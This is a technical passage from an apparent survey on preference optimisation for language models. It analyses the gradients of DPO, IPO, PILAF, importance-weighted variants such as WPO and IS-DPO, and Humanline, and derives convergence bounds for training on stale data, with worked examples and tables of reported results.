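Nobody observes true reward differences, so L_sq serves mainly as a reference for comparing other losses. IPO's loss is also squared, but it can be computed from annotators' labels alone. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its expected gradient equals the gradient for self-play in a preference game when the pairs are newly sampled from the current policy and the sampling distribution is held fixed during differentiation.

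In the game, two players each choose a policy. Player 1 receives

P(a response from π₁ beats one from π₂) − β KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

and player 2 receives the same expression with the roles exchanged. The two payoffs always add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In self-play, a single policy takes both roles. It takes a gradient ascent step on player 1's payoff against a frozen copy of itself, then replaces the copy with the new version.

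The result follows from the same algebra as the squared-loss identity. Let w(y) be the chance that y beats a fresh response from the current policy. Averaged over the labels, IPO's loss pulls the margin of y over y′ towards P(y beats y′) − ½. Once this target is multiplied by the score of y and averaged over y′, all that remains of it is w(y). The expected gradient is −4/β times

E[ ( w(y) − β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) · score of y ],

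which is the self-play direction. Calandriello and colleagues call the two updates identical, which is correct up to this positive factor.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) makes the connection to L_sq more direct with a general form of online IPO. Its loss fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference between the two responses' win rates against a chosen opponent. If the opponent and the sampler are both the current policy, this is L_sq with w in place of r, up to a constant factor. A trainer who doesn't know the win rates can draw a third response from the opponent, have annotators compare each of the other two with it, and use the two labels in place of the win rates. The gradient of a squared loss is linear in the target, so noisy labels that average to the win rates give the same expected gradient.

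Self-play doesn't maximise J, though. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.3 whatever mix of the two the opponent produces. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives A a probability of σ(0.3), or 0.574, while the best policy by J gives it 0.8. Online IPO therefore follows an exact online gradient to a policy that scores lower on J. Its advantage is that win rates exist even when no reward function can describe the preferences, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO, unlike online IPO, has the equilibrium as a stationary point in the two-response case only if annotators are evenly split.

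They also trained 770-million-parameter models to summarise news articles and had PaLM 2, a larger language model, judge the results. Online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 60.8% of the time and beat those of Nash-MD-PG, a policy-gradient method for the same game, 62.1% of the time. Nash-MD-PG has the same expected gradient as online IPO when the reference is not mixed into the opponent. But each Nash-MD-PG update moves the probability of only one response, while each online IPO update moves both, which reduces the noise under a condition that the paper gives. The best Nash-MD-PG run used some mixing, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

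Even a small change to the sampler breaks the match. IPO-MD, a variant from the same paper, draws both responses from a blend of the current policy and the reference. Its gradient differs from that of Nash-MD-PG, although the two still have the same fixed points. The published formula for IPO-MD's gradient lacks a baseline term because it assumes that the policy's score averages to zero under the blend, which is false in general. The error doesn't affect online IPO, which uses no blend.

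### The squared term and the KL gradient

An earlier result, in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, is the special case of the identity in which every reward is zero. The paper approximates each of its losses near a margin of zero by a quadratic that contains a multiple of ½ρ², where ρ = m/β is the difference between the two log-ratios. This term keeps the policy near the reference, as the KL penalty does in J. When the pairs come from the current policy, the term's gradient is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. The paper prints the two gradients as equal, omitting a factor of 2, and credits Richter and colleagues with a very similar result from 2020.

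In the earlier example with a policy of (0.8, 0.2) and a uniform reference, the KL gradient was 0.222. The gradient of ½ρ² is 0.444 on pairs freshly sampled from the policy, exactly twice as large, and 0.693 on pairs sampled from the reference. Sampling from the reference can also change the gradient's sign, but only when there are more than two responses.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* demonstrates the problem with a policy whose single parameter shifts the reference distribution sideways. The KL divergence and the squared term on stored data are both zero when the shift is zero. But the squared term also has local minima far from zero shift, so gradient descent on it may never return the policy to the reference. In offline training on a summarisation task, the KL divergence and the squared term rose together when β was large and the policy stayed close to the reference. When β was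 small, they were much less closely related.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, derive the extra gradient term that appears when the pairs come from the reference policy. It is proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) times the average score of the stored responses. In gradient descent, this term tends to lower the probability of the stored responses, both winners and losers, and the effect strengthens as the policy moves away from the reference. They measured the angle between the offline and online gradients at the best policy in a problem with four responses. For a large β, the gradients nearly coincided. As β fell towards 0.05, the cosine of the angle dropped quickly and could become negative, meaning the offline penalty pushed the policy further from the reference.

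### Why DPO's logistic loss breaks the identity

With Bradley–Terry labels, online DPO's expected step on a pair differs from the squared loss's step in one place. Both are β times the difference in scores, multiplied by

- Δr − m for the squared loss,
- σ(Δr) − σ(m) for DPO.

For small errors, DPO's multiplier is approximately σ′(m)·(Δr − m), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. DPO on fresh pairs therefore behaves like the squared loss with each pair weighted by σ′(m). These weights shrink as the margin grows, so DPO's gradient points in a different direction from that of J.

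Giving DPO a squared loss on the same labels wouldn't solve this. The average label for a pair is σ(Δr), a win rate, so a squared loss gives IPO and its game again. The remaining option is to change how often each pair appears.

### How PILAF repairs the gradient

The reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope is 1/σ′(m) = 2 + e^m + e^(−m). It is 4 at a margin of zero and 56.6 at a margin of 4. If pairs appeared in proportion to their probability under the current policy times this factor, the slope would cancel. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, found a way to draw pairs with these frequencies. They tilt the current policy in two directions, using the implied reward r_θ(y) = β log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x):

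π⁺(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) · exp(r_θ(y)),

π⁻(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) · exp(−r_θ(y)).

π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and π⁻ partly undoes it when β is below 1. For each prompt, the sampler either draws both responses from π_θ or draws one from π⁺ and the other from π⁻. The probability of drawing y from π⁺ and y′ from π⁻ is proportional to π_θ(y)·π_θ(y′)·e^m. Averaging over the order of the two responses adds the matching e^(−m), and the pairs from π_θ supply the 2. The sampler must use π⁺ and π⁻ with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), where Z⁺ and Z⁻ are their normalising sums.

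Feng and colleagues call this exact scheme T-PILAF. Their Theorem 4.1 states that with T-PILAF pairs the gradient of the DPO loss is

−(β/Z̄) ∇J(π_θ) + an error term,

where Z̄ is a positive constant. The loss in the theorem also weights each prompt, because the normalising sums differ between prompts. Without those weights, as Shi and colleagues' version of the theorem makes clear, each prompt in effect has its own step size.

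The length of the error term is at most a constant times the average of (Δr − m)² over the policy's own pairs. As the policy approaches the best one, ∇J shrinks in proportion to the errors in the margins while this bound shrinks with their square, so the two directions agree more closely. A bound on loss values gave no information about the direction in this region. Far from the best policy, the bound on the error term can be too large to guarantee any agreement, because the constant contains the factor 0.1·(1 + e^(2R)), where R is the largest absolute reward, true or implied. This factor is 0.84 for R = 1 and about 2,200 for R = 5.

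Both regions appear in the three-response case with rewards 1, 0.5 and −1, a uniform reference and β = 1. The table gives the expected steps on the logits of A, B and C, rescaled so that the step for C is −1.

| | Policy (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Policy (0.06, 0.03, 0.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of J | (−0.91, 1.91, −1) | (0.66, 0.34, −1) |
| Online DPO | (−1.90, 2.90, −1) | (0.67, 0.33, −1) |
| Online DPO with T-PILAF | (−1.08, 2.08, −1) | (0.53, 0.47, −1) |

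The first policy is close to the best one, and no margin is wrong by more than about 0.4. For this policy, T-PILAF removes most of DPO's error. The second policy nearly always writes the worst response, and its margins against C are wrong by almost 5. T-PILAF gives those pairs very large weights because the policy is confident about them, but the linear approximation that justifies the weights no longer holds. Here, plain online DPO's gradient points closer to the gradient of J. Shi and colleagues warn that if the rewards are large or the policy fits them badly, the second-order error can slow training or even make it diverge. If the policy class can't represent the rewards at all, the error may never vanish, as in the four-response example where PILAF left the harmful response at 25%.

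Following the gradient of J may not be the fastest way to maximize it. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* had earlier used the factor 2 + e^m + e^(−m) with a different starting distribution, uniform over all responses. With a separate logit for each response and a suitable step size, each step then cancels the first-order error in every margin and leaves only second-order error, which explains the quadratic convergence. The gradient of J instead multiplies each response's correction by that response's current probability, so rare responses improve slowly. However, sampling uniformly from all responses is impossible for a language model.

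### PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B

The version of PILAF that Feng and colleagues tested simplifies the theory in two ways. It uses the tilted policies for half of the pairs, which avoids computing Z⁺ and Z⁻. That share is accurate only if the implied rewards vary little among the policy's responses. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the correct share would be 73%, and with a standard deviation of 2 it would be 98%. The tested version also tilts one token at a time, by combining the logits of the policy and the reference, which only approximates tilting whole responses.

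They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness with β = 0.1. A reward model replaced the annotators and supplied only pairwise labels. They tested both iterative and online training, and all the iterative runs started from the same model, which had already completed one ordinary round. The comparison methods were ordinary sampling from the policy, a best-of-8 method that picks the responses with the highest and lowest implied reward, and a hybrid method that uses a modified loss and draws one response from the policy and one from the reference.

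| Sampler | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | J, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online | J, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward and highest J in both settings. In the online runs, its reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling, and most of the gain in J came from a lower KL divergence.

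In iterative DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues put the saving in annotation and computing costs at over 40% in their introduction and around 40% in their results. The saving in annotation is clearer than the saving in computing because, by their count, a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary pair, since sampling from a tilted policy requires running both the policy and the reference. A run that needs 40% fewer pairs therefore saves only about 10% of the computation for generation, though it saves 40% of the training steps.

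These results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that its mechanism produced them. PILAF's pairs also differ more from each other than ordinary pairs do, which could help even if the gradient were no closer to that of J. Best-of-8 produces contrasting pairs without the correct weights, and in the online runs its J was about halfway between those of ordinary sampling and PILAF. Another test started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary sampling, the KL divergence climbed quickly while the reward gains faded. PILAF was unsteady at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL. The theorem explains this poorly, because its error term can be largest when the policy is badly fitted. Feng and colleagues suggest that the tilted policies explore more widely and so help the model escape the overfitted starting point.

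### What the theorems require of the sampler

The squared-loss identity holds only if both responses are independent draws from the current policy and the trainer does not differentiate through the sampling. The result on ½ρ² and the KL gradient requires the same conditions. So does the equivalence between online IPO and self-play, which also requires labels that reflect current preferences between those responses. Choosing the best and worst of several samples, or removing pairs of near-identical responses, violates the independence condition. T-PILAF requires draws from the current policy and both of its tilted versions, in proportions that depend on the prompt. It also requires the prompt weights in the loss and margins that are already close to the true reward differences.

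All four results describe the expected gradient at one policy. Each update changes the tilted policies and the correct pair frequencies, so the pairs used for one step no longer give exactly the right gradient for the next.

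## Reweighting stored data to imitate fresh samples

A weighted average over stored pairs can equal an average over fresh ones. Let μ be the data source, meaning the model or models that wrote the stored responses, and give each stored pair the weight

w = π_θ(y|x) π_θ(y′|x) / ( μ(y|x) μ(y′|x) ).

This is how many times as often the current policy would produce the pair as the source did. For any loss ℓ on a labelled pair,

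E_μ[ w · ℓ ] = E_π_θ[ ℓ ],

as long as μ gives some probability to everything that π_θ can write. Statisticians call this importance weighting. The labels need no weight of their own if the same annotators would label both sets, because the probability of the label then cancels.

In the earlier case, annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, β = 1 and the stored pairs come from a uniform reference. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.8, a stored pair of A and B has a weight of 0.64, a pair of two A's has 2.56 and a pair of two B's has 0.16. Weighting raises the DPO loss on the stored data from 0.597 to 0.631, which is the online value.

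### Detached and differentiated weights

The weight contains π_θ, so a trainer has to decide whether to differentiate it. The product rule gives

∇(w · ℓ) = w ∇ℓ + ℓ ∇w, where ∇w = w · (score of y + score of y′).

Averaged over the stored pairs, w∇ℓ is the frozen-sampler gradient and ℓ∇w is the sampling term that SAIL adds to online DPO. If the trainer detaches the weights, so they are treated as constants, only the frozen-sampler gradient remains.

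Detaching the weights takes one function call and doesn't change the value of the loss at any θ, on any dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.631 either way when A has a probability of 0.8. But with detached weights the probability of A stays at 0.8, the optimum of J, while with differentiated weights it settles at 0.722, as it does under the self-sampled loss.

*Lightning OPD* (2026) uses the same identity for distillation, in which a model learns from the scores a stronger model gives its responses. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain offline gradient.

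### Rare responses and absent ones

Importance weighting corrects the three-response case in which stored pairs reversed the training step. In that case, responses A, B and C had rewards 1, 0 and −1. The policy at the start of training generated them with probabilities 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02, while the source of the stored pairs generated them with probabilities 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. The table shows one step on the squared loss under different detached weights.

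| Weights on the stored pairs | A with B | B with C | A with C | Step on the logits of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.054, 0.432, −0.486) |
| Full ratio | 19 | 0.053 | 1 | (0.486, −0.432, −0.054) |
| Ratio capped at 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.053 | 1 | (0.096, −0.041, −0.054) |
| Policy's probabilities, no denominator | 0.228 | 0.012 | 0.008 | (0.006, 0, −0.006) |

Weighting by the full ratio gives exactly the online step, but only on average. Pairs of A and B make up 2.4% of the stored data, and each has a weight of 19. In a batch of 32 pairs, there is a 46% chance that none appears, and a step on such a batch raises B's logit when it should lower it. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 1,000 stored pairs are equivalent to about 16 fresh ones here.

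If the source never writes C, no weight can help, and differentiating the weights does harm. Suppose the source writes only A and B, equally often, and A always beats B. The policies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.03, 0.91) have the same unweighted loss, as before. Their weighted losses are 0.458 and 0.005, so the policy that nearly always writes C, the worst response, has a much lower loss. This happens because the weights now average the probability that the policy writes a pair without C, rather than 1. That probability is 0.81 for the first policy and 0.0081 for the second, so gradient descent on differentiated weights can lower the loss by moving probability onto C. Detaching the weights removes this incentive, but the updates become a hundred times smaller at the second policy and contain no information about C.

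Long responses make the weights extreme even when the two models are similar. If the policy gives each token 1.05 times the source's probability, the ratio is about 131 after 100 tokens and about 17,000 for a pair of such responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a bound on the estimation error that is proportional to the largest weight. If the largest weight is 17,000, keeping that bound at its unweighted level would take about 300 million times as many comparisons.

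Practical methods therefore shrink the weights, which introduces bias. With a cap on the weights, the step in the table still points in a direction that raises J, but it lowers C's logit more than B's, when B's should fall eight times as much as C's. Another method raises each weight to a small power. Ackermann and colleagues use a power of 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01.

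The method applies these weights when retraining the reward model in RLHF, so that the model fits the responses the current policy generates. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with this method. The method also resets the KL reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-seed comparison, that reset alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Because the weights are so flat, the reset probably accounts for much of the gain.

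Reinforcement learning methods that reuse old samples have the same problem. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies their corrections by whether the ratio covers a token or a whole response and by how the method clips or masks it. One of these methods, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which would be 1.05 instead of 131. In the theory of *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), preserving the gradient requires the whole-response ratio, but the practical update uses detached weights token by token. The form of clipping also affects the gradient. *DISPO* (2026) explains that PPO-style clipping sets a token's update to zero once its ratio leaves the allowed range, while other methods keep the update and limit only its weight.

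### Weighted preference optimisation

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each stored pair by π_θ(y_w|x) · π_θ(y_l|x), with no denominator, and does not backpropagate through the weight. The paper justifies this with a thought experiment in which pairs are drawn from the current policy and kept only if they are in the dataset, where the label is known. The kept pairs appear in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

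Ackermann and colleagues object that the correct weight is the ratio of the policy's probability to the source's, so WPO reproduces the online loss only if the source wrote every response equally often. The thought experiment accounts for how often the policy would write each pair on a given list, but not for how the list was made. The source produced the list, so it contains more of the kinds of pairs that the source wrote often. In the last row of the table, the weighted step is better than the unweighted one, but it leaves B's logit unchanged when it should fall.

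Having only one pair per prompt in the dataset limits the correction further, because the weights can then change how much each prompt counts but not which responses the model learns from.

For real responses, WPO replaces the probability of the whole response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Suppose this mean is 0.50 for one 100-token response and 0.45 for another. The policy is about 38,000 times as likely to generate the first, but the first response's weight is only about 1.1 times as large. WPO then divides each token's probability by the average probability of a freshly sampled token, so that the policy's own responses get weights near 1 even on prompts where it is uncertain.

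On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, WPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral 7B model to 24.4%, from 20.6% with DPO. WPO without the division reached 22.0%. For Llama-3 8B, WPO raised the win rate from 28.2% to 33.8%. These gains came from data that other models wrote and required no extra generation.

It is less clear that they came from imitating online training. When Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by the loser's probability alone, results were about as good as with both factors. Weighting by the winner's probability alone usually did worse than plain DPO. An importance weight needs both factors, so a simpler explanation is that WPO helps by reducing the updates that push down responses the model would rarely write. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO still falls short of training on fresh samples.

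Later comparisons of WPO with DPO are mixed. In Ackermann and colleagues' results, WPO was ahead in three of six combinations of model and task and behind in the other three, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model on pairs in which a human recording was the winner and the model's own output was the loser. With β = 0.01, the word error rate rose from 3.87% before training to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO. Neither method made any of the tested human recordings more likely. Reweighting therefore did little to prevent DPO's failure on winners from outside the model.

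### The ratio against the reference

IS-DPO, the importance-sampling method of Nguyen and colleagues, restores the denominator by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by the product of the two responses' ratios π_θ/π_ref. They prove that when the stored pairs come from the reference, the weighted loss equals the online loss in expectation, and that the weighted gradient of ½ρ² follows the KL gradient, as the unweighted gradient does on fresh pairs.

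The loss formula doesn't specify whether to detach the weights. Detaching them fits both the proof, which keeps them outside the gradient, and the text, which describes the weight as multiplying the update. If the weights were differentiated, the part of the theorem about the loss's value would still hold, but the gradient would include the sampling term. The printed formula for the cap also has a problem, because it takes the maximum of the weight and the limit, and a cap requires the minimum.

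The denominator in IS-DPO's weights is correct only if the reference model generated the data. In the three-response example, the policy still equals the reference, so every weight is 1, and the update is the same as without weighting and lowers J. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used to test IS-DPO, contains responses from other models, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs.

Their main experiments concern over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps moving away from the reference while its answers stop improving or get worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts for two passes over the data, using a larger reward model in place of human judges to label the pairs and score the results. With β = 0.01, scores for DPO and two regularised variants peaked after 30–40% of the data, then declined as KL divergence grew. IS-DPO's scores improved or held steady, and its KL divergence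 levelled off at about 30. With β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference than the other methods and scored higher.

The best cap was about 2.7, with a win rate of about 92%. Much larger caps let a few pairs dominate, as expected from the earlier calculation of effective sample size. On dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's.

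Nguyen and colleagues attribute the levelling off to shrinking weights. The average ratio on the stored responses fell during training, so the updates became smaller and training effectively stopped early. They consider this a benefit because it keeps the policy from extrapolating to responses without labels. But if the reference policy generated the data, the ratio should average exactly 1 for every policy. An average well below 1 means that the sample lacks the responses the policy now generates, so the weighted loss no longer estimates the online loss. By shrinking the updates, the method can prevent over-optimisation without following the online gradient. The experiments don't test how closely the method imitates online training, because they include no online run.

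### Humanline: two changes and a matching score

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, report that offline training can match online training after two changes to the loss:

- Syncing: every k steps, the trainer copies the policy's weights into the reference model, after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With k = 1, the reference is always one update behind.
- Clipping: the trainer limits each token's ratio π_θ/π_ref to a range, here 0.22 to 4.48, before the ratio enters the loss. A token outside the range adds a constant to the loss and nothing to the gradient.

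The experiments covered DPO, GRPO and KTO, a loss for single responses marked good or bad. The online and offline runs used the same reward model and about the same amount of data. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 8B had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when trained online as when trained offline, and the two changes closed that gap. The table gives the win rate corrected for answer length, then the uncorrected one.

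| Model and loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, DPO | 18.1% / 16.1% | 24.8% / 20.2% | 25.0% / 23.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO | 17.4% / 14.1% | 22.2% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 19.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, GRPO | 15.5% / 12.6% | 25.2% / 18.1% | 25.1% / 18.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, DPO | 56.6% / 45.2% | 67.5% / 61.4% | 66.5% / 74.2% |

The match is close on the corrected win rate, where standard errors are around 1.5 points. On the uncorrected win rate, KTO gained almost nothing, and the 27-billion-parameter model remained 13 points behind online training. Syncing produced most of the improvement, but closing the gap also required clipping. With GRPO, the Humanline run took less than a sixth of the online run's time.

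In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and generated responses every 64 steps in batches 64 times as large. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With Humanline, accuracy on MATH500 was 59.3%, the same as with online training. Syncing at every step made these runs collapse, so they used k between 12 and 24. The policy itself had generated the responses at most 64 updates earlier, so this result applies to iterative training, not to a fixed dataset from another model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO tolerated a similar delay without either change.

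Neither change is importance weighting, because the clipped ratio compares the policy with its own recent copy and does not use the probability that the source assigned to a response. At the first step, the policy and its copy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the trainer clips nothing. The first Humanline DPO step is therefore an ordinary offline DPO step, which lowers J in the three-response example.

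Syncing also changes the objective. With k = 1, the margin measures only the last update, so it stays near zero and the loss stays near log 2, however good or bad the policy is. Each pair keeps a weight of about β/2 instead of losing weight as the policy learns it, which may be why syncing helps. But the loss no longer depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In the 80% example, the stored pairs would push A's probability past 0.8 towards 1. The online DPO runs in the comparison also reset their reference, once per round, so the matching scores come from two procedures that both lack the fixed reference in J.

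Liu and colleagues limit their claim for the method to stored responses that are likely under the starting model. The least likely quarter of their data, with typical token probabilities between about 0.36 and 0.70, gave significantly worse results than the rest. They call the match "an empirical regularity as opposed to a formal guarantee".

The condition is a sensible warning sign. In the three-response example, the starting model gives the stored responses a typical probability of only 0.16, compared with 0.47 for its own samples. But high likelihood doesn't ensure coverage. A dataset that contained only B would have a typical probability of 0.60, higher than that of fresh samples, but the model would learn nothing from its pairs.

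### Proposition 3.4 and gradients

The theory behind Humanline comes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of extreme outcomes. Liu and colleagues define the outcome of a response as log π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and its value to a person as a bounded function v of that outcome. Let ω be the distribution of outcomes as people perceive it, and Q the distribution that the training data provides. Their Proposition 3.4 amounts to

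|utility under ω − utility under Q| ≤ ‖v‖∞ · √( 2 KL(ω ‖ Q) ),

where utility is the average of v and ‖v‖∞ is its largest absolute value. The proof is a standard argument: the difference in averages is at most ‖v‖∞ times the total difference in probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the latter by the square root. If values lie between −1 and 1, a KL divergence of 0.005 keeps the utilities within 0.1 of each other. At a KL divergence of 2 or more the bound is empty, since two such averages can never differ by more than 2.

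The proposition compares values at one policy and doesn't bound gradients. When the policy equals the reference, every response has an outcome of zero, so any two datasets have the same distribution of outcomes. The KL divergence between those distributions is zero, and the proposition correctly gives the datasets equal utility. Their gradients can still differ, because gradients depend on the responses' scores, and responses with the same outcome can have different scores. In the three-response example, which starts at such a policy, a step on one source's pairs raises J while a step on the other's lowers it.

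The later step from perceived probabilities to clipping has a separate gap, because its proof assumes that the current reference model generated the responses, which is false when the dataset came from another model.

A similar argument can bound the difference between gradients under stronger assumptions. The KL divergence must compare distributions of responses instead of outcomes, the gradient on any single pair must have length at most G, and the same annotators must label responses from both the policy and the data source. If K is the KL divergence from the policy to the data source, the frozen-sampler gradient and the offline gradient differ by at most 2G√K. The factor is 2 and not √2 because each pair contains two independent responses. The bound doesn't cover the sampling term. It is 0.2G at K = 0.01 and about 11G at K = 30, roughly where IS-DPO levelled off. The second value is uninformative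 because two gradients of length at most G can never differ by more than 2G.

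## From a bounded gradient error to a guarantee over many updates

The bound of 2G√K limits the difference between two gradients at a single policy. A training run takes thousands of steps, and each one can move the policy further from the source of the stored pairs. A guarantee for the whole run requires bounds on both how fast the gradient error grows with this drift and how much harm the accumulated errors can do.

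### From drift to bias

Suppose a trainer refreshes its pairs only occasionally, so the stored pairs come from an older version of the policy, π_old. Each pair gives an update vector of length at most G. These vectors average to ∇J when the pairs come from the current policy, as they do for the frozen-sampler squared loss after rescaling. Their average over pairs from π_old is ∇J plus a bias.

The total variation distance (TV) between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of responses. We can use it to bound the bias in three steps.

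1. If a quantity always lies between −G and G, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2G times the TV between them. Applied to the component of each update vector along the bias, this limits the length of the bias. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build their bounds on the same inequality.

2. The distributions here are over pairs. Changing the source of one response shifts the pair distribution by at most the TV between the two policies, and each pair has two responses. The bias is therefore at most 4G·TV.

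3. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so the bias is at most 4G√(KL/2).

Applying Pinsker's inequality to the pairs directly gives the earlier bound of 2G√KL, which is slightly smaller.

For a KL divergence of 0.02, the bias is at most 0.4G. At 1/8, the bound reaches G. Because the length of ∇J is also at most G, the bound can no longer rule out a step in the opposite direction. At 0.5, the bound is 2G, which is vacuous because it holds for any two sources of pairs.

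The true bias can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, β = 1, the reference is uniform, and the policy has moved from the reference to a probability of 0.6 for the better response. The KL is 0.02, and the gradient is 0.149 on the stored pairs and 0.143 on fresh ones, a bias of 0.02G. In the three-response case where stored pairs reversed the step, the TV is 0.36, so the bound is 1.44G, which is too large to rule out a reversal.

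These KL values are summed over all the tokens in a response, so a total of 0.02 for a 500-token response averages 0.00004 per token. The PILAF runs ended at a KL of 12 to 35 from the reference, so a dataset sampled from the reference is far outside the useful range long before such a run ends.

### What a persistent bias does

Two conditions on J turn the bias bound into a statement about many updates. J is smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, as defined earlier for the difference between two losses. It satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ if, at every θ,

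‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ · (J⋆ − J(θ)),

where J⋆ is the highest possible value. (This μ is a number and has nothing to do with the data source μ in the importance weights.)

Let each update be θ ← θ + η(∇J + b), with a bias b no longer than B and a step size η of at most 1/L. Smoothness gives

J(new θ) ≥ J(θ) + (η/2) · ( ‖∇J‖² − ‖b‖² ).

Using the PL condition to replace ‖∇J‖² gives

new gap ≤ (1 − ημ) · old gap + ηB²/2,

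where the gap is J⋆ − J(θ). After T updates the gap is at most

(1 − ημ)^T · (first gap) + B²/(2μ).

The first term shrinks geometrically, but the second, the bias floor, does not shrink. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020) prove this with sampling noise included in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*. The noise adds ηLσ²/(2μ), where σ² is its variance. A smaller step size reduces this term but does not change the bias floor. The floor can't be improved in general, because on a quadratic with curvature μ, a constant bias of length B makes gradient descent converge to a point whose objective value is exactly B²/(2μ) from the optimum. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) gives a floor of the same kind for a wider class of biases.

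Substituting 4G√(KL/2) for B gives a floor of at most 4G²·KL/μ. Suppose G = 1, μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1. Since ∇J has norm at most 1, the PL condition limits the initial gap to 1.

| Largest KL before a refresh | Floor | Gap after 100 updates, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.006 |

The floor in the last row exceeds the largest gap that the PL condition allows, so it gives no information. For any G and μ, the floor is 8·KL times that largest gap. The theorem is therefore informative only if the data are refreshed before the KL reaches 1/8.

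For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance the policy has moved. If successive updates point in the same direction and 32 of them produce a KL of 0.02, then 8 produce 0.00125. Refreshing every 8 updates instead of every 32 therefore lowers the guaranteed floor from 0.16 to 0.01. Cutting the step size to a quarter would lower the floor by the same amount but slow progress.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this tradeoff between refresh interval and step size in experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. In asynchronous training, the trainer updates the policy while an older copy is still generating responses. When they trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models with GRPO, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of updates between refreshes of that copy. Their bias bound has the same form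 as the one above, a constant times the learning rate times the number of updates since the last refresh.

The number of updates since the data was generated is not enough to tell whether training will remain stable. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on data 8, 16 and 32 updates old, and the runs collapsed at around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively, while the run on fresh data stayed stable. But in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reused each batch for 32 updates with no measurable loss in performance, provided the trainer clipped the probability ratios. Without clipping, it lost 3.5 to 6.3 points. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so it is safer to set the refresh interval by measured KL than by a number of steps.

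Ajalloeian and Stich show that if the bias is always shorter than the gradient by a fixed factor, the floor disappears and training reaches the exact optimum, only more slowly. In the two-response example, the bias is 4% of the gradient, and both are zero at the best policy because every pair's update vector is zero there. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of updates, the best policy remains a stationary point on another policy's data only if the update uses either whole-response importance weights or a KL penalty with the right baseline. The squared loss meets the second condition. But this doesn't keep the bias smaller than the gradient earlier in training, and at the start of the three-response case the bias is 1.6 times as long as the gradient.

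### A surrogate that transfers

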